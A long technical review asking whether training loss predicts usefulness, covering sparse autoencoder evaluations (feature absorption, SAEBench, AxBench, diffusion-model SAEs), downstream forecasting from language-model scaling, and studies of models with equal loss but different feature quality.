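A better average fit to natural proteins doesn't guarantee better performance on every task. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues) found that larger models or more pretraining brought no improvement on many protein-property tasks. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models get worse at predicting the effects of mutations beyond a certain size. Larger models tend to assign natural proteins higher likelihoods, but when those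 likelihoods are very high, the models predict similar effects for nearly all mutations, so their predictions no longer separate harmful mutations from harmless ones.

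## Why is the training loss of sparse autoencoders a poor guide to their usefulness?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can lower its loss by dividing concepts among its features in ways that make individual features less accurate. People use SAEs mainly for their individual features, so an SAE can become less useful as its loss falls. SAEs are the natural comparison for GLP because researchers train both on the same kind of activations. In the probing tests on Llama, GLP's best units beat SAE features. But an SAE only reconstructs the activation it receives. It isn't a full generative model, because it doesn't model which activations are likely and has no procedure for generating new ones. Its problems therefore apply to GLP only where GLP shares their cause.

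### The loss and its stand-ins

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard SAE loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, ‖h‖₁ is the total strength of the active features, and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Either way, more active features make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison of losses needs SAEs with about the same L0, the average number of active features.

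Papers on SAEs usually report two related measures. Variance explained is 1 minus the variance of the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. "Loss recovered" measures the effect on the host model's text loss when reconstructions replace its activations:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the host model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing a layer usually raises the loss so much that differences between SAEs barely affect the score. In Levinson (2026), *MetaSAEs*, one SAE raised the text loss of GPT-2 large from 3.47 to 3.56 nats and another raised it to 3.58. If zeroing the layer raised it to 10 (an invented figure), both SAEs would score between 0.98 and 0.99, about 0.003 apart.

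These measures became standard partly because they improve predictably. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted scaling curves to SAE losses in 2024, which gave developers a clear target. That paper also tested SAEs by probing, but Karvonen and colleagues say that most work on improving SAEs mainly checks whether reconstruction improves at a given sparsity.

### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

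Suppose the activation for any text about a mammal contains a vector m of length 1, and texts about pigs add a second vector p, also of length 1 and at right angles to m. Out of 100 texts about mammals, 10 are about pigs. An SAE with two features could represent these activations in two ways.

In the first, one feature stands for m and is active on all 100 texts, and another stands for p and is active on the 10 about pigs. In the second, the "pig" feature points along m + p, so it can by itself reconstruct a pig text, and the "mammal" feature is inactive on those texts.

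| | Separate features | "Pig" absorbs "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features, summed over 100 texts | 110 | 100 |
| Total strength of active features | 110 | 104.1 |
| Mammal texts the "mammal" feature misses | 0 | 10 |
| AUC of the "mammal" feature | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The second dictionary has the lower loss for any positive λ, because one feature of strength √2 is penalized less than two features of strength 1. But its "mammal" feature is a worse detector. Switching this feature off to remove the idea of mammals from the host would have no effect on the texts about pigs.

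Replacing the penalty with a limit of one feature per text doesn't help, because the first dictionary then has a squared error of 1 on every pig text, while the second still reconstructs every text perfectly.

Karvonen and colleagues describe an example of feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features respond to those words instead. The gaps are hard to notice because anyone who inspects the texts that activate the feature most strongly will see only correct examples.

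Merging concepts can lower the loss too. Levinson cites an "Einstein" feature that Bussmann and colleagues decomposed into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". If those three concepts had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, three separate features would add 3 to the sum of strengths, while one merged feature would add only 1.73. Levinson grants that Einstein may deserve his own feature, but steering with a merged feature risks bringing in concepts the user didn't want.

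A larger dictionary lets general concepts split into more specific ones. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active feature for each. Such an SAE would just list the activations and explain nothing about the host model.

GLP's loss has no sparsity term, so it doesn't favour absorption or merging in this way, but it also doesn't reward units for matching human concepts.

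### Better reconstruction without better features

To test whether the usual measures track usefulness, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and their L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The researchers scored them on loss recovered and on seven metrics that test the features more directly. One of these tests edits features so that the language model places Paris in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there. Another starts with a classifier that relies partly on gender to predict someone's profession, and measures how well switching off a few features removes that bias.

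Gains in the reconstruction measures did not reliably improve the other metrics. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, with the smaller ones trained to reconstruct activations on their own. A small dictionary cannot hold a feature for every animal, which presumably favours a "mammal" feature that also covers pigs. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than other designs on the reconstruction measures but best on five of the eight metrics, especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. Their advantage on separating concepts grew with the size of the SAE.

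A developer who chose a design by its reconstruction score would therefore have rejected the one with the better features. This is strong evidence against the selection claim for SAEs, although two of the five metrics, probing and absorption, are diagnostic tests rather than practical tasks. Karvonen and colleagues still consider good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary, and an SAE that reconstructs badly is unlikely to describe the host model faithfully.

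The benchmark scores can't be checked directly against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore checks six of the SAEBench evaluations using an artificial model whose features are known.

Levinson makes a more controlled comparison between two SAEs with the same number of features, L0 and training data. One had an extra penalty on features that a small second SAE could easily rebuild from shared components, since such features are likely to merge concepts. The penalty raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%, but it also raised the average interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For this score, a language model reads a description of a feature and tries to tell real examples of the feature's activity from altered ones.

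The improvement is small, and only 51.6% of matched features scored higher with the penalty. In one of Levinson's own examples, the ordinary SAE had a single feature for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The penalised SAE separated "too hot" from "me too", but the two new features scored lower, at 0.681 and 0.174. A higher loss isn't good in itself, either. The heaviest penalty raised the error by 13% to 20% and made features more likely to be active together, which is the opposite of what Levinson intended.

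### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A feature that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. For detection, each method had to separate texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model graded the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so one low grade lowers it sharply. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

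| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAEs did worse than DiffMean on both tasks, even though DiffMean needs only a small labelled dataset. A classifier that just counted words reached an AUC of 0.914 on detection, about the same as the best-chosen SAE features. These results agree with the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

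The two SAE rows use the same SAEs, so their loss is the same. Choosing features by how well they separated 144 labelled examples raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The mismatch between detection and steering is larger for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. An SAE's detection and steering results also depend on how people choose the features, so no single number for the SAE could be enough to predict both.

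AxBench doesn't test whether an SAE with a lower loss would have done better, because Wu and colleagues used one existing SAE per layer. They also warn that part of the poor result comes from the automatic labels, which often describe individual words rather than more abstract concepts. Detection improved sharply when they chose features using examples, which supports this, but the steering scores suggest that better labels alone wouldn't be enough.

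### Variance explained and steering in image models

Two 2026 studies of image generators compare SAEs more directly on reconstruction and usefulness. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its 18,432 features, so the rest were useless for finding concepts. An SAE can score this well by reconstructing only a few directions if those directions hold most of the variance.

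They then steered images with 15 SAEs per generator, all from the same layer. The task was to change one attribute of an object, such as turning a green dress red, in 1,000 cases covering 100 concepts. The score was the increase in similarity between the edited region and a text description, as measured by the image–text model SigLIP 2.

The table shows four of the SAEs for SANA-Sprint. Centring means starting the SAE's bias at the average activation. JumpReLU SAEs learn a minimum strength for each feature.

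| SAE | Variance explained | L0 | Steering gain (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, centred | 0.946 | 87 | 33.4 |
| TopK, no centring | 0.964 | 64 | 32.1 |
| JumpReLU, centred | 0.968 | 94 | 31.1 |
| JumpReLU, no centring | 0.967 | 110 | 25.6 |

The two JumpReLU SAEs explain almost the same share of the variance, which makes them close to a matched-loss comparison, but the centred one steers much better. Xu and colleagues point to the number of features with enough example images to be searchable, which was 4,397 for the centred SAE and 2,255 for the other. Of the four SAEs, the one with the L1 penalty steers best, although its reconstruction is the worst.

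For each generator, their published figures give variance explained on the same scale for 12 of the SAEs. Across those 12, the Spearman correlation between variance explained and steering gain is −0.23 for SANA-Sprint and −0.55 for Nitro-1-PixArt. If better reconstruction predicted better steering, both correlations would be clearly positive. The negative values don't show that better reconstruction harms steering, because there are few SAEs, they differ in L0, and much of the pattern comes from differences between designs.

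*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval et al., 2026) shows that how well the loss predicts usefulness can depend on which errors it includes. In an image diffusion model, the activations at one denoising step are largely predictable from those at the previous step. An ordinary SAE uses much of its capacity on this repeated content. The paper's alternative, ReSAE, learns to reconstruct only what a linear prediction from the previous step misses.

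They compared an ordinary SAE with ReSAE, giving each 3,840 features and the same L0. Each did better on the measure it was trained on. The ordinary SAE explained more of the variance in the activations (0.58 against 0.47), and ReSAE explained more of the variance in the unpredictable changes (0.31 against 0.18). To test which was more useful, they switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, and trained a classifier to identify the step at which the switch happened from the change in the SAE's features. The classifier picked the right step out of four 45% of the time with ReSAE and 31% with the ordinary SAE, where guessing would give 25%.

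Accuracy on this test fell from 51% with a ReSAE dictionary of 1,920 features to 35% with one of 15,360, although larger dictionaries usually reconstruct better. Some of the fall may come from fitting a classifier with so many inputs to only 1,160 examples. But accuracy also fell, from 44% to 39%, when the classifier used only the five most informative features.

When image distortion was equal, the two designs' steering gains differed by less than the measurement uncertainty. ReSAE explained less variance, yet it was clearly better on the other task and not detectably worse at steering. Yeung and colleagues conclude that reconstruction alone isn't enough to rank SAEs for interpretation.

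### Choosing the right features

Defenders of SAEs can reply that many of the poor results come from how researchers choose features, and the D-Scope experiments support this. Searching for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses, so Xu and colleagues also searched for the difference between "red dress" and "dress". On SANA-Sprint, this raised the average steering gain from 21.8 to 30.6 without changing the SAEs. They used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the images, which may exaggerate the improvement. Xu and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that choosing features by their effect on the host model's output, instead of by the inputs that activate them, can improve steering in language models.

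SAEs do help with some tasks. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. In the D-Scope study, a single SAE feature detected nudity in 118 held-out images with an AUC of 0.980. In another experiment, researchers suppressed artistic styles by editing one feature per style. On SANA-Sprint, editing the target style's feature in the chosen SAE prevented a classifier from recognising that style in 53.8% of images, compared with 3.5% when they edited a feature for a different style.

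To suppress styles on SANA-Sprint, Xu and colleagues chose a TopK SAE without centring because it removed the most style while leaving other content largely intact. For changing attributes on the same generator, the centred SAE with the L1 penalty worked best, although it explained less of the variance. Because the best SAE differed between the two tasks, ranking the SAEs by loss could not have identified it for both.

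## How well does a language model's text loss predict what it can do?

Language models trained on the same text to the same loss usually get similar benchmark scores, whatever their size. But the relationship between loss and score differs from task to task, is often hard to extrapolate, and shifts when the training text changes. Much of the expectation that a lower loss makes a model more useful comes from language models, which researchers have tested on standard benchmarks for years. Predicting usefulness from loss is also easier for language models than for SAEs, because most of these benchmarks use the same predictions that training improves.

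### One corpus and one curve

Du and colleagues made the strongest early case that text loss predicts what a model can do. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture. They were tested on 12 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, ranging from factual questions to maths problems.

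The table shows how closely the scores of the three larger models tracked their training loss on six of the tasks.

| Task | Spearman | Pearson | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −0.996 | −0.994 | Improve from the start |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | −0.996 | −0.994 | Improve from the start |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.977 | −0.963 | Improve from the start |
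| GSM8K (maths problems) | −0.975 | −0.874 | Flat until about 2.2 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | −0.831 | −0.884 | Flat until about 2.2 |
| MMLU (exams in English) | −0.804 | −0.903 | Flat until about 2.2 |

These correlations support the trend claim, but that claim is easy to satisfy. The better evidence is that checkpoints of all three sizes fell on the same curve for each task, as the equal-loss claim requires. The 28 smaller models largely did too, although they reached similar losses through very different combinations of size and data. Du and colleagues judged this from the plots and did not test whether size would improve the prediction once the loss was known, so they could have missed a small advantage for larger models.

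The result depends on the models sharing a corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off the published plots for four LLaMA models, which were trained on a different corpus. For each task, most of the points again fell on one curve, but early in training the largest model did worse than smaller models at the same loss, possibly because of smoothing in the plots. These points show agreement only within the LLaMA family, because losses on different corpora aren't directly comparable.

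### Tasks that stay at chance

MMLU scores stay at chance until the loss falls to about 2.2, and C-Eval and both language versions of GSM8K have nearly the same threshold. This undermines the forecasting claim. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition explains why some abilities seem to appear at a certain size. Suppose models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters train on the same amount of text and reach losses of 2.4, 2.3 and 2.1. Only the largest will score above chance, but the 3-billion-parameter model might too if longer training brought its loss down to 2.1.

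Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a model gets no credit for almost choosing the right answer. Du and colleagues therefore tried two smoother measures on MMLU and C-Eval. The first, the probability the model gives to the right option, also began to rise only near the threshold. The second, the Brier score, is the squared error in the probabilities of the options. It improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get by ignoring the question and giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter.

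The evidence for the equal-loss claim is weaker on these tasks. All 28 smaller models scored near chance, so their agreement provides little support, and the claim depends on the three larger models.

### From text loss to a correct answer

An exam score is several calculations away from the text loss. For a multiple-choice question, the steps are as follows.

1. The score depends on the model's loss on the right answer to one question, which can differ a lot from its average loss on the corpus.
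2. The probability of the right answer is exp(−loss on that answer).
3. Dividing this by the total probability of all the options on offer gives the right answer's share.
4. The model gets the point if the right answer has the largest share.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation from the loss on the right answer to the final score. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and for each question they measured how well the result of each step correlated with the computation used in training.

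Step 2 keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't weaken the correlation with computation. The correlation first weakens at step 3. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the loss on the right answer had a correlation stronger than 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions, compared with only 40% for the right answer's share. The correlations were weaker still for accuracy. The measures ranked in the same order for most combinations of benchmark and model family.

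The wrong options cause this, because steps 3 and 4 depend on their probabilities, which can vary by orders of magnitude between models that give the right answer the same probability. In a hypothetical example, a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gets worse at answering even as its loss on the right answer improves.

| Option | Earlier model: probability | Earlier model: share | Later model: probability | Later model: share |
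|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.012 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.53 |
| Melbourne | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The probability of "Canberra" triples between the earlier model and the later one, so the loss on the right answer falls from 3.91 to 2.81. But the later model has also learned how often "Sydney" appears in text about Australia, and the probability of "Sydney" rises almost sevenfold. As a result, the later model gets wrong a question that the earlier one got right. The Brier score, which is smoother than accuracy, also gets worse, from 0.37 to 0.65.

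Schaeffer and colleagues stress that such changes may not cancel out across many questions. For example, if models tend to learn popular misconceptions before they learn the facts, they could start getting many questions wrong at about the same stage of training.

This undermines the forecasting claim more than the equal-loss claim. If every model with a loss of 2.0 gave "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", they would all get the question wrong, and models with equal loss would still have equal scores. But nobody could have predicted the mistake from the loss on "Canberra" alone. Benchmark averages can be much more regular than scores on single questions, so the strong correlations that Du and colleagues found are compatible with these results.

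### When the training text changes

One way to avoid the trouble with wrong options is to predict the loss on the right answers and stop there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed a formula in 2024 that links a model's losses on two datasets:

L₂ ≈ K(L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here L₁ could be the loss on ordinary text and L₂ the loss on the right answers to an exam. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given corpus can reach on each, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. Halving the excess loss on text halves the excess loss on the answers if κ is 1, but reduces it by only 29% if κ is 0.5.

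Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the formula on one architecture and one training recipe. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the curve. They varied factors including the training corpus, the tokenizer and the architecture, one at a time. The architectures included Mamba, which processes text quite differently from a transformer.

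Changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially, and removing duplicate documents from a corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings made little difference. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference too, although one group of existing models lay noticeably off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this was because those models used the same weights to read and predict tokens.

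These results extend the equal-loss claim beyond a single architecture, provided that the training data stay the same. But they concern the loss on the right answer, which doesn't take the wrong options into account. A good forecast of that loss may therefore not be enough to predict accuracy. On ARC Challenge, for example, the Mamba models' loss followed the formula even though their accuracy never rose above chance.

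Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training data carefully for the tasks they care about and can choose the architecture for efficiency. A GLP's training data is a set of activations, and Luo and colleagues used the same set throughout their scaling tests. By analogy, a GLP trained on activations from other text might have the same loss but be better or worse at finding concepts.

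In translation, even the loss on the task itself can be a poor guide to quality. Isik and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on different mixtures of languages and then trained them further to translate. More pretraining text improved both the translation loss and translation quality when the text suited the task. When the match was poorer, the loss still fell as pretraining text was added, but quality sometimes fluctuated or got worse. This undermines even the trend claim, at least for models trained further on a task that their pretraining text covers badly.

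### How many tasks improve predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. They asked how often the score followed the simple curve

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

which turns the relation into a straight line once the loss has been exponentiated. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

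This is strong evidence against relying on the forecasting claim for any particular task. It is weaker evidence against the other claims, because the 28 irregular tasks failed for different reasons. Scores that get worse as the loss improves contradict the trend claim. A sudden jump in scores doesn't contradict it, and models of different sizes could still jump at the same loss. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say better methods may make more tasks predictable. Gadre and colleagues had themselves reported that averages over many tasks were easier to predict than individual tasks, which helps developers who want a generally capable model but not those who need a specific skill.

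The details of an experiment can also change the shape of the curve. A second study used ten of the same tasks with different models and test formats. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a clean curve in the second study, but in the first its scores changed direction as the loss fell. One difference was that the first study offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Someone who tested only those models could have wrongly concluded that loss and score were unrelated.

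Comparing models trained on different corpora is also difficult because their losses must be measured on a common validation text, and the choice of text can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on a collection of 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the validation text reversed which corpus looked better.

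A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code. A model trained on it can reach a given loss on code while still fairly weak at ordinary English, but a model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss. So when the training corpora differ, equal loss on one text doesn't imply equal ability, and applying the selection claim can lead to opposite conclusions depending on which text the researcher picks.

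### Choosing training data from small runs

Training a large model on every candidate corpus is too expensive, so developers have to choose a corpus beforehand. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well small models can guide this choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which corpus gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks.

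Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. By the usual estimate, training each of those models takes about 2% of the computation needed for a billion-parameter model. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong, though many of these were probably between corpora that perform almost equally well. Two runs on the same corpus could differ by a couple of percentage points.

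Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a more elaborate method, which fits one curve to predict loss from computation and another to predict accuracy from loss. With the same amount of computation, none led to better choices than the simple ranking. The curves would have to be accurate enough to predict small differences between corpora, and the errors of the two fits add up.

The ranking used the small models' task scores, so this success isn't evidence for the selection claim about pretraining loss. But it does show that the probabilities used to calculate accuracy are worth measuring. On five of the ten tasks, the small models predicted better when the researchers replaced accuracy with the raw probability of the right answer, or even the total probability of all the options. Measures that subtracted or divided by the probability of wrong answers didn't give this benefit.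 This fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that performance is harder to predict when the wrong options enter the calculation.

Using probabilities in this way made several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of programming, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the computation. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with 10 million parameters. Other tasks remained hard to predict. For example, decisions based on BoolQ accuracy were barely better than chance until the experiments used checkpoints from the billion-parameter runs.

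### Choosing a design when the data stay the same

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the most direct defence of choosing designs by their loss. They accept that many task scores are hard to forecast, as two of them had argued the year before, but point out that a developer may not need a forecast. Suppose that, for a fixed corpus, a model's loss determines its level of ability on every task. Then a design that reaches every loss with less computation also reaches every available level of ability with less computation, even if nobody knows what those levels are.

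The argument uses the equal-loss claim to support the selection claim, so it depends on models of different designs having equal ability when their loss is equal. Lourie and colleagues largely take this premise from Mayilvahanan and colleagues and illustrate it with their own small models. They compared transformers that rescale their activations before each block of computation (pre-norm) with ones that do so afterwards (post-norm). On several tasks, both kinds fell on the same curve relating loss to accuracy.

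This comparison is useful support, but its models had at most 134 million parameters. Models this small score close to chance on many exams, so their scores will be similar whatever their design. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that show some signal at small sizes, such as ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions. The argument also doesn't rule out exceptions like the ones Liu and colleagues found on simplified text, where larger models did better at almost the same loss.

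Even when the loss is a fair basis for choosing between designs, small experiments can measure it badly. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They could see no regular relation between loss and scale when they tried 4 random configurations per model size. The relation was visible with 64 configurations and accurate with 256. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A design can therefore look worse than another because its developers tried fewer settings.

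Extrapolating the loss far beyond the trained models is riskier still, because the result depends increasingly on the estimated floor. When Lourie and colleagues gave each design its own floor, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm at sizes they hadn't tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the floor was shared. They preferred pre-norm because it did better at the sizes they measured and was easier to tune.

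### Forecasting with more than the average loss

Some newer methods use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over tokens hides useful information. For example, two models could have the same average loss while one was better at predicting common words and the other at predicting names and numbers. Only the second would do well on factual questions. The paper trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on a task from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores on that task. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted S-shaped curve.

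The improvement is evidence that past scores and token losses together contain information that the average loss lacks, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. The method also needs earlier scores on a task, so it can't be used for a task on which no model has been tested. It is unclear whether the network would predict a jump like the one on MMLU from checkpoints that all scored at chance.

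Accuracy can also be predicted from training computation without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions. In that setting, computation may predict accuracy as well as loss does, because each largely determines the other when the training recipe is fixed.

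Loss on the right answer can serve as a substitute only for some tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that such measures need a closed set of answers. Many multiple-choice exams meet this condition, but a request for an essay or a working program has many good responses. A model may write a good one while giving a low probability to the response the researcher chose as the reference.

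Developers usually continue to train a language model after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, and this can change its scores substantially without changing the pretraining loss. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can improve results on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tasks with a threshold at a loss of 2.2. Their curves describe models before any such training, so two released models with the same pretraining loss could still score quite differently.

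## Can models with the same loss differ in usefulness?

Language models with almost the same loss can differ by several percentage points in how well a classifier works on their hidden features, and a model with a higher loss can be better after further training. Comparing models with the same loss is the most direct test of whether loss is enough to predict usefulness, because any remaining difference must come from something the loss doesn't measure. The clearest comparisons use artificial text, but studies of ordinary text and molecules have found related problems under more realistic conditions.

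### Text with a known loss floor

Two real models rarely have exactly the same loss, so a difference in their usefulness might be due to the small difference in loss. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by training models until they were close to the minimum possible loss, where their losses could hardly differ. They used artificial text from three sources, for which they could calculate this minimum.

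The first source of text was a random grammar that builds sentences of up to 32 words out of nested phrases of 50 kinds. The tasks were to name the kind of phrase that spans 32 words (task A), 16 words (task B) or 8 words (task C). The second source moved at random among 100 hidden states and produced a word at each step, and the task was to name the hidden state at a given position. The third was OPT, an existing language model, limited to its 2,000 most common tokens. The tasks for this text were two standard English tasks, one of them on sentiment.

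The models learned to predict one masked token from the rest of the sentence. The loss floors were 3.196 for the grammar, 3.758 for the hidden states and 1.865 for the OPT text. Liu and colleagues mostly measured usefulness by freezing each model and training a linear probe on its hidden features. They first used a random projection to reduce the features to 512 numbers, so probes on large and small models had the same number of inputs. The GLP scaling test had no such control.

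### Three routes to the same loss

The simplest way to get models with the same loss but different probe accuracy was to keep training after the loss had stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising, by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden states.

Another method was to use larger models. With the loss already near its floor, extra size raised probe accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden states and 2.0 on the OPT text, so the gain was smallest on the most realistic text. A large network could in principle copy a small one, for example by setting its extra weights to zero, and would then have the same features. Training evidently finds a different solution. Liu and colleagues call this tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss an implicit bias.

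In the third method, they sabotaged the model. At each step they trained a probe on part of the task's data, then adjusted the network to make that probe do badly on the rest while keeping the pretraining loss low. The table compares the sabotaged model with a normal one of the same size (235 million parameters) and with a "look-up table".

| Model | Loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
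| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose hidden features are the correct probabilities for each token. Liu and colleagues could calculate those probabilities, so they trained a probe on them without building the model.

The sabotaged model has an excess loss of 0.010 above the floor, a quarter higher than the normal model's 0.008. But the look-up table has no excess loss and the worst features of the three, so differences in excess loss can't explain the ranking.

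The look-up table also tests the theory of Saunshi and colleagues, which assumes that a linear classifier can solve the task from the correct probabilities. A classifier on a trained network's features did better than one on the look-up table, by 18.7 points on task A and 9.5 on task B, so accurate prediction can't fully explain why hidden features are useful.

The sabotaged model and the look-up table prove that the loss doesn't determine the quality of the features. But nobody would make either in practice, so we can learn little from them about how much ordinary models differ. The gains from size and longer training are a better guide to that.

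### Flatness as a second predictor

Liu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, the flatter ones had better features. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise its loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter. Adding independent random noise of variance s² to every parameter of a model at the floor raises the loss by about s²/2 times the trace, so a smaller trace means a flatter model.

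On task C, the normal and sabotaged models both had a loss of 3.20, but the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among grammar models of different sizes with almost equal losses, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues also suggest why training would lead to flat models. Text is partly unpredictable, so each batch of examples pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction, even when the loss is already at its minimum. They prove, under some conditions on the shape of the loss, that these small shifts gradually move the parameters to flatter regions without changing the loss. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, not the more complex optimisers that developers normally use.

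A toy language shows why flatter solutions might have better features. Every sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model must predict a hidden one. It can do this by counting with two hidden units or by combining many random features. Both solutions predict perfectly, but only the counting units are naturally suited to a new task, measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution for a one-layer transformer transfers to this task. They expect a proof for more general settings to need new mathematical tools.

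### Why models of different sizes can still share a curve

These results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that language models of different sizes fell on the same curve relating loss to benchmark scores. Both sets of results can be right, for three reasons.

One factor is how far the loss is from the floor. On the grammar text, models with up to about 9 million parameters reached a lower loss as they grew. Beyond that size, the loss stayed the same while accuracy rose. A plot of accuracy against loss would slope at first and become nearly vertical close to the floor. Liu and colleagues say that reaching the floor on real, large-scale data currently takes too much computation, so models of ordinary text are probably still on the sloping part.

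Du and colleagues also kept the training method and architecture fixed, which leaves fewer ways for models with equal loss to differ. A change in architecture alone can make such models differ in usefulness, as Tay and colleagues found when they compared deep and shallow transformers in *Scale Efficiently* (2021).

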